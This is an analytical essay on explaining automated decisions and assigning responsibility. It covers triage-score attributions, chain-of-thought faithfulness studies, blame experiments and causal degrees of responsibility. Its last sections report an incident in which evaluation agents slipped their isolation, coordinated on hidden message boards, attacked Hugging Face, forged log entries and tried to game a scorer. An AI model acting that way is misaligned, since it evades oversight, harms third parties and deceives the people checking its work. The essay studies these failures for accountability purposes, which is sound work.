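Here *h* is the heart rate, *a* is 1 for patients over 60 and 0 otherwise, and *c* is 1 for patients with chest pain and 0 otherwise. Doctors immediately see anyone who scores 50 or more. A 65-year-old woman arrives with jaw pain, nausea and a heart rate of 86, but no chest pain. She scores 20 + 8 + 10 + 0 = 38, so she waits, and has a heart attack in the waiting room.

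Which input mattered most for the patient depends on whom she is compared with. The table compares her with a low-risk patient (heart rate 70, aged under 60, no chest pain) and with the hospital's average patient (heart rate 80, based on a population in which 30 per cent are over 60 and 60 per cent have chest pain).

| | Compared with a low-risk patient | Compared with the average patient |
|---|---|---|
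| Reference score | 20 | 43 |
| Heart rate of 86 | +8 | +3 |
| Over 60 | +10 | +7 |
| No chest pain | 0 | −15 |
| Her score | 38 | 38 |

Both columns are correct. In the first, her age weighed most and the lack of chest pain contributed nothing. In the second, the lack of chest pain weighed most and is the whole reason she scored below average. Whoever chooses the reference patient therefore influences which input ranks first, and a developer facing a lawsuit would have a reason to prefer the first column.

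A model is *transparent* if a person can work out its output by hand, but few real models are that simple. Most learned models need a separate method to construct a *post-hoc* explanation, after the output has been produced. One such method, LIME, varies the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights it reports belong to that formula, which approximates the model only near the case in question.

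A *saliency map* highlights the areas of an image that most affected the result. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that such a map does not adequately describe what the model did with those areas. The map could highlight the same patch of a scan whether the model relied on it for a good reason or a bad one.

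An attribution can still be useful in a dispute, although it cannot show whether 25 points was a reasonable weight. It can show that the lack of chest pain kept this patient's score low, and her lawyers could then ask the developer about it, because women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pain.

### The smallest change that would have mattered

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. If *f* is the model, *x* the actual input and *d* a measure of distance between inputs, we find the *x*′ that minimizes *d*(*x*, *x*′) while *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*).

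The patient was 12 points short. A heart rate of 110 would have given her exactly 50, and chest pain would have given her 63. The designer's definition of *d* determines whether 24 more heartbeats a minute counts as a smaller change than a new symptom, so this method also leaves room for choice.

A counterfactual explanation is useful as evidence because anyone with the same version of the model can test it by changing the one input and checking whether the output changes. This resembles the lawyer's question of whether the harm would have happened "but for" some act, but the test shows only what the model would have done, not what would have happened to the patient.

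A true counterfactual can also mislead. The hospital could change the patient's recorded sex, run the model again and still get 38, because sex is not an input. It could then truthfully tell a court that the model would have given a man with the same symptoms the same score. But this test does not address the complaint, which is that women more often have those symptoms during a heart attack than men do.

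### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that actually produced the output. A rule trace is faithful if the program generates it from the rule that ran. Post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, and a judge or a patient can usually assess only whether one sounds plausible. An unfaithful explanation can sound better than a faithful one because a simple medical reason is easier to follow than a thousand small statistical effects.

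The problem is most acute for language models, which can write fluent explanations. Many produce a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before the final answer. It looks like a record of how the model reached that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a chain of thought as faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning mechanisms the model used. Those mechanisms are hard to inspect, so researchers look for inconsistencies in the model's behaviour.

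One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning is to change the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is missing, it probably did not depend on that half.

Another approach is to plant an influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Researchers record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers search its reasoning for any mention of the hint.

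Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint on two models that are now old, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's 39 per cent.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers twelve newer *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. It used 498 questions and six kinds of misleading hint, and examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. These models produce a passage of "thinking" and then a separate answer for the user. In 55.4 per cent of the cases, the hint appeared in the thinking but not in the answer. The rate ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across models, so a finding about one model does not reliably predict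 how another will behave. In *Lie to Me*, a companion study, the hints changed between 20.2 and 44.6 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses ordinary questions instead of planted hints, which are artificial and might not reflect what happens in ordinary use. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a different argument each time, at least one argument was probably not the real basis for its answer. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

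### Written reasoning as evidence

Suppose a hospital's language model recommends against admitting a patient, and her family suspects that a note about her insurance influenced it. The model's written reasoning covers only her symptoms. How much does this explanation help the hospital?

Say that an investigator initially thinks it equally likely that the note did or did not influence the recommendation. If influential facts appear in the reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and facts without influence never do, the probability that the note mattered, given that the reasoning omits it, is

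(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

The omission has lowered the investigator's estimate only from 50 to 43 per cent, so it does little to clear the hospital. If the reasoning had given the insurance note as a reason, that would have been much stronger evidence against the hospital, though not conclusive, because a model can write down a consideration that made no difference to its answer. The 25 per cent figure comes from exam questions and may be quite wrong for a hospital, but at any low rate of disclosure an omission would still be weaker evidence than a mention.

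Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite such results. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but it may be unable to complete a task with many steps unless it works through them in text. On this view, the reasoning behind a long plan to get around a security check deserves more weight than the reasoning behind a one-word answer. Most disputed recommendations in a hospital or a bank are probably closer to the one-word answer.

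The family would get better evidence from an experiment. If the hospital kept the full prompt and can still use the same version of the model, an expert can delete the insurance note and run the model again. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the expert would need many runs with the note and many without. A clear difference in refusal rates would show that the note mattered, whatever the reasoning contained, but would not prove that the note decided the original run.

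The hospital should keep the thinking as well as the answer, since anyone who reads only the answer may miss an influence that the thinking mentions. This may not be possible, because some companies show customers only a summary of the thinking.

### Experiments on explanation and blame

Explanations also affect whom people blame. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) took their question from a hospital where a robot delivered supplies. Their experiment varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, especially if the robot was more autonomous, but they blamed the robot no less.

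A plausible reading is that people who see a robot do something odd suspect that a colleague caused it, and an explanation removes the suspicion. If so, a hospital that installs a robot whose actions go unexplained makes its staff look more at fault than they are.

The effect of autonomy has held up. In a later experiment at NC State, participants usually blamed the robot when they were told that it was autonomous and the human was only monitoring it. The evidence on explanations is less consistent. The workshop slides *Transparency and Responsibility Attribution in Smart Product Failure* describe a test with messages about cooking a turkey. Some gave only the temperature and cooking time, while others also explained that the bird was heavier than average. The more transparent the product was, the more people blamed it and the less they blamed themselves. The slides are a bare outline, so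 this is weak evidence.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports the most thorough test, three studies with 1,153 people in all. Participants read a short story about Taylor, a job applicant or patient described as either a woman or African American. In the first study, an AI system rejected Taylor for a programming job. In the other two, a hospital's system classed Taylor as non-critical, and Taylor either received medication after a long wait or died. The system gave no reason, an ordinary reason (such as too little experience), or a discriminatory one (such as that Taylor was a woman). Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its "user" deserved. The "user" was the deployer, meaning the company or hospital, rather than an individual operating the system.

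Ordinary explanations did not affect how much blame any of the three received, even when the researchers pooled all the studies, but discriminatory explanations did. The table gives the share of the variation in blame that the type of explanation accounted for, after controlling for the other factors in each study.

| Study by Lima and colleagues | Participants | AI system | Developer | Deployer |
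|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job application | 209 | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Emergency patient, gender | 406 | 2% | 6% | 2% |
| Emergency patient, gender or race | 538 | 0% | 7% | 1% |

When the system gave a discriminatory reason, people blamed the developer more and the deployer somewhat more, but hardly changed their view of the machine. The patient's death had its largest effect on blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since the developer decides how the system reasons and the deployer decides where to use it.

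These results do not directly contradict Kim and Hinds, whose participants judged themselves and people they were working with. Lima and colleagues asked strangers to judge organisations in a story, and gave them single-sentence explanations that anyone could understand. But the results count against the idea that an explanation by itself directs blame to the right people. At least in these stories, the effect of an explanation depends on whether it reveals something wrong.

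### Explanations that shift responsibility

Some of the same researchers had argued in 2022 that explanations can move responsibility in the wrong direction. Their argument starts from *meaningful human control*, which the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use to decide when people remain responsible for an autonomous system. It has two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people consider morally important (*tracking*), and at least one person must understand what the system can do and its likely effects (*tracing*).

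A post-hoc explanation is meant to help its recipient understand the decision, so an outsider may think that the recipient satisfies the tracing condition and that control has passed to them from the developer. Lima and colleagues object that this understanding may be false, as with a saliency map, or useless. For example, if a bank tells an applicant that she has too little collateral, she may be unable to do anything about it. Developers also choose what an explanation contains, so they can use it to draw attention away from their own role.

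The 2022 article is mainly about the people affected by a decision, such as the loan applicant. It extends the argument to users only briefly, noting that they may absorb responsibility from designers because they are close to the harmful decision. The triage case illustrates this. Suppose the screen tells the nurse at the desk that the lack of chest pain lowered the patient's score, but hospital policy forbids her to change the order of the queue. After the heart attack, the log will show that the explanation was on her screen for an hour, even though she could not act on it.

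The article also predicted that people would blame a system more if it explained itself, but the 2023 experiments did not support this. They did not test whether explanations shift blame to the recipient, because nobody asked participants how much blame Taylor deserved.

Other experiments give some support to the worry about operators, though none of them isolated the effect of explanations. *In the loop, out of sync (2026)* reports two experiments with 780 people about a triage error that killed a patient. In the second, the system either met or failed the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it failed them, people blamed the hospital's IT staff and board more, but the nurse's share of the blame did not change significantly.

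*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, and 36 per cent gave some of it to the AI system. When the researchers told them that a machine cannot legally bear fault, its share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of these cases, depending on the method of calculation. The jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so fault taken from one party had to go to another. Blame has no fixed total when people can rate each party freely. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?* (Schoenherr and Thomson, 2024), ratings for operators, developers and AI added up to more than 100 per cent, and in the 2023 studies people who held the machine responsible blamed its developer more. The nurse is therefore at greater risk from a court that must apportion fault than from public opinion.

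The reply to the 2022 argument is that people cannot contest a decision whose reasons are hidden. Sandra Wachter and her co-authors proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, challenge it, and see what they would have to change to get a different one. The subpostmasters, for example, could dispute Horizon's figures but had no account of how it had reached them. The 2023 results also support the reply. When the system's explanation showed that it had rejected Taylor because she was a woman, people blamed the organisations that had built and used it.

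Lima and colleagues recognise that few companies would let their software print such a reason. They add that anyone who claims intentional discrimination under American employment law already has the burden of proof, and that an explanation designed by the other side can make the claimant look well equipped to meet it when she is not. This is a good argument for requiring faithful explanations and access for independent experts, but not for withholding explanations. Lima and colleagues also accept that responsible use of these systems requires explanations, but they prefer transparent models to post-hoc accounts and want binding regulation to keep developers from escaping responsibility.

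People also may not use the explanations they receive. Under some rules, including US rules on clinical software, it matters whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. But Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that participants in an online study often spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. A clinician with two minutes for each patient may do the same without being careless.

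*Preference for explainable AI* reports an experiment on lending decisions in which participants could penalise others who had accepted biased recommendations. Penalties were 51 per cent higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the risk score.

The explanation gives the triage nurse knowledge, but responsibility also requires control. To hold her responsible, an investigator would need to show that she had the authority and time to move the patient up the queue. A manager who saw the same explanations every week and could have changed the policy would have had both knowledge and control.

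## From the record to a cause and a share of responsibility

To compare the triage nurse's responsibility with that of the manager who could have changed the policy, an investigator usually takes four steps. First, she builds a timeline from the record. Second, she asks what would have happened if each event had gone differently. Third, she identifies the events that made a difference as the causes. Finally, she asks which of the people behind those causes had a duty to act differently and the means to do so.

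For the invented infusion pump, the timeline is the eight-row log, after the investigator has merged the vendor, pump and bedside monitor records and corrected for their clocks. Finding the cause is harder because it depends on what would have happened under different conditions, which no log records. She can answer some of these questions by experiment, such as by putting the old software on a spare pump, typing 5 and watching it deliver 5 mL/h. But she can only predict whether the nurse would have stopped on seeing "5 mg/h". The best way to support that prediction is to show both screens to other nurses and count how many notice the unit.

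### The but-for test

A *but-for cause* is an event without which the harm would not have happened. The pump case has at least three. If the vendor had not changed the default unit, 5 would have meant 5 mL/h. If the screen had shown the unit, the nurse would have corrected the rate (assuming she read it). If she had not pressed "confirm", the pump would not have started.

The but-for test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the pharmacy had also filled the bag at 1 mg/mL, twice the strength on its label. Even with the old software, the nurse's setting of 5 mL/h would have delivered 5 mg an hour, the same overdose that the update causes with a correct bag. With both faults, the patient gets 10 mg an hour. Removing either fault would still leave an overdose, so neither is a cause under the test, and the vendor and the pharmacy can each clear themselves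 by pointing to the other's fault.

Lawyers address this problem with the *NESS test*, which counts an event as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The pharmacy's mistake counts as a cause because a double-strength bag and the nurse's confirmation were together enough for an overdose, while the confirmation with a correct bag and the old software would not have been.

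The but-for test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, borrow an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, and under the test her throw wrongly doesn't count as a cause.

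### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern start from a definition of causation that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. It keeps the but-for question but lets the investigator ask it in altered circumstances. Event A is a cause of outcome B if both happened and some set of changes to other events would make B depend on A. A second condition rules out causes that never took effect. With A in place, B must still happen under those changes, even when the investigator resets any of the events between A and B to what actually happened.

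Billy's throw does not meet that condition. If the investigator supposes that Suzy did not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If the investigator also holds that fact fixed, the bottle does not break even though Billy throws, so his throw was not a cause.

The *degree of responsibility* of A for B is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before B depends on A. If A is not a cause, its degree is 0. Suzy's throw becomes decisive after one change, the removal of Billy's throw, so her degree is 1/2 and Billy's is 0.

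In an 11–0 vote, one voter switching sides only makes it 10–1. That voter could change the result only if five others switched first, making it 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

| Case | Event | *k* | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump, as logged | Update | 0 | 1 |
| | Screen without a unit | 0 | 1 |
| | Nurse's confirmation | 0 | 1 |
| Pump, with a double-strength bag as well | Update | 1 | 1/2 |
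| | Pharmacy's mistake | 1 | 1/2 |
| | Nurse's confirmation | 0 | 1 |
| Vote of 6–5 | One vote for the winner | 0 | 1 |
| Vote of 11–0 | One vote for the winner | 5 | 1/6 |
| Vote of 1001–0 | One vote for the winner | 500 | 1/501 |

The pharmacy's mistake halves the vendor's update's degree of responsibility but leaves the nurse's confirmation at 1, because neither fault could affect the patient until she pressed the button. The last necessary step tends to keep a degree of 1, however many faults came before it.

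The degrees also depend on what the record contains. If nobody had recorded which rock hit the bottle, the investigator would know only that two rocks were thrown and the bottle broke, and she would count each throw as a cause with a degree of 1/2. With only the shortened pump log, she would still give the nurse a degree of 1, and the vendor would probably not appear.

Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports a study by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the responsibility of group members in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the judgements better than either a simple but-for model or a model that scored each player by how far off their count was. However, results from a counting game may not carry over to a death in hospital.

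### Blame and belief

The degree of responsibility takes all the facts as known, including those the people involved did not know. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the *degree of blame* separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed before acting. If the agent thought several situations possible, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the action would have had degrees of responsibility *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on in those situations, then

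blame = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + …

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose that when the nurse confirmed, she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the pump was in mg/h. Her confirmation would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for an overdose if the pump was in mg/h, and 0 if it was in mL/h, because there would be no overdose. Her blame is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. A vendor that released the update and thought it 90 per cent likely that the pump would be in mg/h has a blame of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

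The vendor's figure is based on the assumption that its staff also knew what nurses type and what the screen leaves out. If they knew about the new unit but had never thought about nurses' habits, they would have put the risk of an overdose much lower, and the vendor's figure would be lower as a result. Chockler and Halpern recognise this difficulty when they discuss a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They suggest that what he *should* have believed may matter more than what he did believe.

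The formula can't supply that number. Perhaps a careful nurse who saw "check dose" would have raised her estimate from 5 to 20 per cent, and the blame would then be 0.2. Old logs help a little, because they show how often the same alert had been a false alarm.

Neither measure divides responsibility into shares that add up to 1. In the original pump case, the three degrees add up to 3. Someone who needs percentages could scale 0.9 and 0.05 to about 95% and 5%, but these would change if the hospital were included in the calculation.

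### Duty and reasonable care

Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately leave a person's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions of responsibility and blame. By those definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

The most serious omission for an investigator is duty. Every event in the next table has a degree of 1 if the nurse would have acted on a warning.

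| Event | Party | Duty | Could the party have prevented the overdose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders 5 mL/h | Doctor | Prescribe a safe dose | Only by withholding a correct treatment |
| Update changes the default unit | Vendor | Warn customers when an entry changes its meaning | Yes, by announcing the new unit or keeping the old one |
| Screen shows no unit | Vendor | Design a display that staff can read correctly | Yes, by adding four characters |
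| No warning reaches the ward | Hospital | Check updates before staff rely on them | Yes, if it knew or could have found out about the change |
| Nurse presses "confirm" | Nurse | Check the rate against the order | Perhaps, by recalculating from the pump's settings |

The doctor is as much a cause as the vendor, but she did her job. The numbers don't reflect that because they don't include any standard of conduct.

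The usual legal standard is reasonable care, which does not require people to prevent harm at any cost. In an American case of 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed it as an inequality. It is negligent to omit a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Printing "mg/h" on the screen would have cost the vendor almost nothing and the possible loss was a life, so even a very small *P* makes the omission negligent. The nurse's precaution was more burdensome, since she would have had to redo the arithmetic for each infusion on a busy ward. With an opioid, it might still have been reasonable to expect that of her.

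### Hindsight bias

The investigator has to estimate both *P* and the nurse's 5 per cent after the patient has come to harm. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known historical conflict and telling some of them how it had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the other participants did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it.

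In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgments of negligence. Some participants decided whether a city should take a precaution against flooding, and three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others acted as jurors after a flood and read much the same evidence, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. A warning to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

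Hindsight bias directly affects the degree of blame but, in principle, not the degree of responsibility, which assumes full knowledge. A reviewer who decides that a careful nurse would have seen a 40 per cent chance of trouble, when 5 per cent was reasonable, judges her eight times as blameworthy as she was.

Showing reviewers the record only up to the moment before the harm, mixed in with similar records that ended well, may work better than a warning. If they cannot pick out the dangerous one, it is unfair to say the nurse should have.

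### Finding the faulty agent in a log

The log of a team of AI agents may run to hundreds of steps, so investigators would like a program to find the error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, for instance by searching the web.

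They call an agent's mistaken action a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to fit, would turn failure into success. If a failure has several such errors, they choose the earliest. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their own labels and settled these cases by discussion.

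The language models did much worse. One method gave the model the whole log at once, another gave it the log step by step, and a third had it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. At best, the models named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On the one system that engineers had built by hand, the best method found the right step 8.77 per cent of the time. The reasoning models in the test, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

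The labels also have weaknesses. The definition lets the investigator repair everything after the first decisive error, so an agent that made an early mistake can be blamed for the whole failure even if a later agent would have ruined the task anyway. The experts also judged what would have happened, but did not re-run the systems to check. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that re-running them should be required, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a benchmark with several perspectives on a failure instead of one.

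CulpaBench is the most useful successor for questions of responsibility. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, built it from simulated accidents among factory robots. They modelled its structures on 42 public records of real robot accidents and generated more than 1,000 incidents. They planted the causes themselves and checked them by re-running each incident, so the right answer does not depend on an expert's opinion. The right answer can also be "both of them", "the one who did nothing" or "nobody".

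### Grading responsibility with Audita

Du and Chen's own system, Audita, combines a tamper-evident record with Chockler and Halpern's degrees. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in a Merkle tree. After a harm, it works through three stages:

1. It discards every command whose effect never reached the harm, as Billy's rock never reached the bottle.
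2. It grades the remaining commands. Two that would each have sufficed get 1/2. A required command that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, counts as an event too, so a failure to act can be a cause.
3. It re-runs the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls.

The report on each party follows the law of negligence. It gives the party's duties, any breach of them, whether the breach made a difference, and the harm. If an agent broke a rule but this made no difference, the report therefore records the breach but does not list the agent as a cause of the harm.

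Du and Chen tested Audita on real model behaviour, using a team of language models that solves maths problems. A planner divides up the work, three solvers answer, an aggregator combines their answers, and a verifier checks the result. The researchers introduced faults and compared each method's degrees of responsibility with the correct ones. An error of 0 means a perfect match.

| Method tested by Du and Chen | Error |
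|---|---|
| A language model names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Change one step at a time and see whether the outcome changes | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each party's contribution over all possible combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without them | 0.159 |

The comparison favours Audita because the "correct" degrees come from the same theory that Audita applies. Under that theory, 95 to 98 per cent of the failures had two causes, a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that had a duty to catch it, so a method that may name only one culprit cannot get them right. The difference between Audita and Shapley values is small enough to be chance, and with the smallest model Shapley values were more accurate (0.041 against 0.111). Audita's perfect score on CulpaBench is also measured against its own theory, so it shows mainly that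 the program does what its designers intended.

CulpaBench is more informative about the language models that acted as judges. Given an accident that was nobody's fault, they named a culprit in every run, although the instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. In another set of incidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent the order to halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs, unless the list of candidates included the party that should have sent the order. These were fairly small open models, but a company that uses one to review its accidents could repeatedly blame people who were not at fault.

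Du and Chen also show that the finding of culpability depends heavily on the choice of duties. When they kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. They prove that a malicious insider can turn an innocent agent into a genuine but-for cause, for example by doing harm only if that agent has sent a particular message. No record can prevent this, so the innocent agent is protected only by a finding that it breached no duty.

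Their guarantees rest on three assumptions: the system behaves identically when re-run, agents influence each other only through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. They offer the result as evidence for courts and insurers but do not claim that it divides legal liability.

### The Hugging Face logs

The assumption about the recorded channel failed on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking ability on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Agents that should have worked in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, and many then attacked Hugging Face. The two companies connected their records on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials among the agents' stored files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

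The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, and established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also trace some chains of delegation. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

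METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they wanted to pass off a cheated answer as a real one. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts and detect the cheating. OpenAI's version did not check transcripts, so they could have submitted the answer they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions online, though it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. Both accounts rely on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted.

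The logs left much uncertain. The transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so METR reconstructed the time of each action. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Resets had wiped some of the rest. METR also does not know why a large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July.

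In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked entries so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out better forgeries. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organisations mean different logs. Agents could also have altered the message board, because the copy dates from 20 July, a day after they had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR thinks this unlikely.

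The transcripts often ran to millions of words or parts of words, too many for METR to read, so it gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. These analysing agents wrote more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and they often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR says it noticed no lies from them but might have missed some. The headline counts are probably sound because METR checked them in several ways, but its account of what particular agents were trying to do deserves less confidence.

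METR did not investigate what people at OpenAI knew. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its safeguards and its response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR's own report puts the formal start at 26 June but adds that nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. For the human side, then, the only detailed source is OpenAI itself:

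| Date | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders link unusual activity to ExploitGym agents using a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI repairs the system, which also erases the board |
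| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |

OpenAI adds that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums this up as a failure to act on several warnings.

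The but-for test gives different results for different decisions. Stopping the run on 27 June might have changed little, because the agents rebuilt their board within about two days of losing it, and OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack had been trained while an earlier board was in use. Keeping the evaluations closed after 6 July would have prevented this attack, because it grew out of the runs that began on 7 July. The decision to resume therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1. How much the people who made that decision are to blame depends on how likely they thought such an attack was, or how likely they should have thought it was.

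OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. This is partly fair, because nobody had seen a group of agents do this before, and an alert about odd network activity looks far more ominous now than it did in June. But hindsight doesn't explain why the leaders lacked information that their responders had. That gap is more like AECL's failure to follow up accident reports.

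OpenAI has tested one cause by experiment. It reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products, and in preliminary results the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100, which is good evidence that running the models without those protections mattered. The evidence on impossible exercises is only a correlation, though a strong one. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

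The role of training is less certain. OpenAI found that similar behaviour had become more common during one training run and had earned rewards, which "may have contributed". Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because METR had no access to the main model and OpenAI has since locked it away. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would reliably address it. METR acknowledges this could take months.

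### The dispute over the responsibility gap

OpenAI calls the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is close to the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that a machine that learns acts on rules that nobody wrote, that its makers often cannot read, and that may keep changing while it is in use. In his view, nobody then has enough control over the machine's actions to be responsible for them, so society must either give up such machines or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

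A complete record shows what the machine did, but Matthias's argument concerns what people could foresee beforehand. The record therefore does not refute the argument, though it weakens it for later cases. After May 2026, OpenAI had evidence that its agents would improvise ways to communicate, and anyone who had read that evidence could no longer call the behaviour unforeseeable.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is really four gaps. The last column of the table applies their distinction to records.

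| Gap | What is missing | What a record can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who meets the conditions for blame | Show who knew of the danger and could have acted; it cannot create knowledge that nobody had |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part in the outcome to those affected | Help them reconstruct it, if they understand the system well enough |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | Help only if outsiders can see it |
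| Active responsibility | People who know of, and are able and motivated to meet, their duty to prevent harm | Make past failures visible, but only to those who look |

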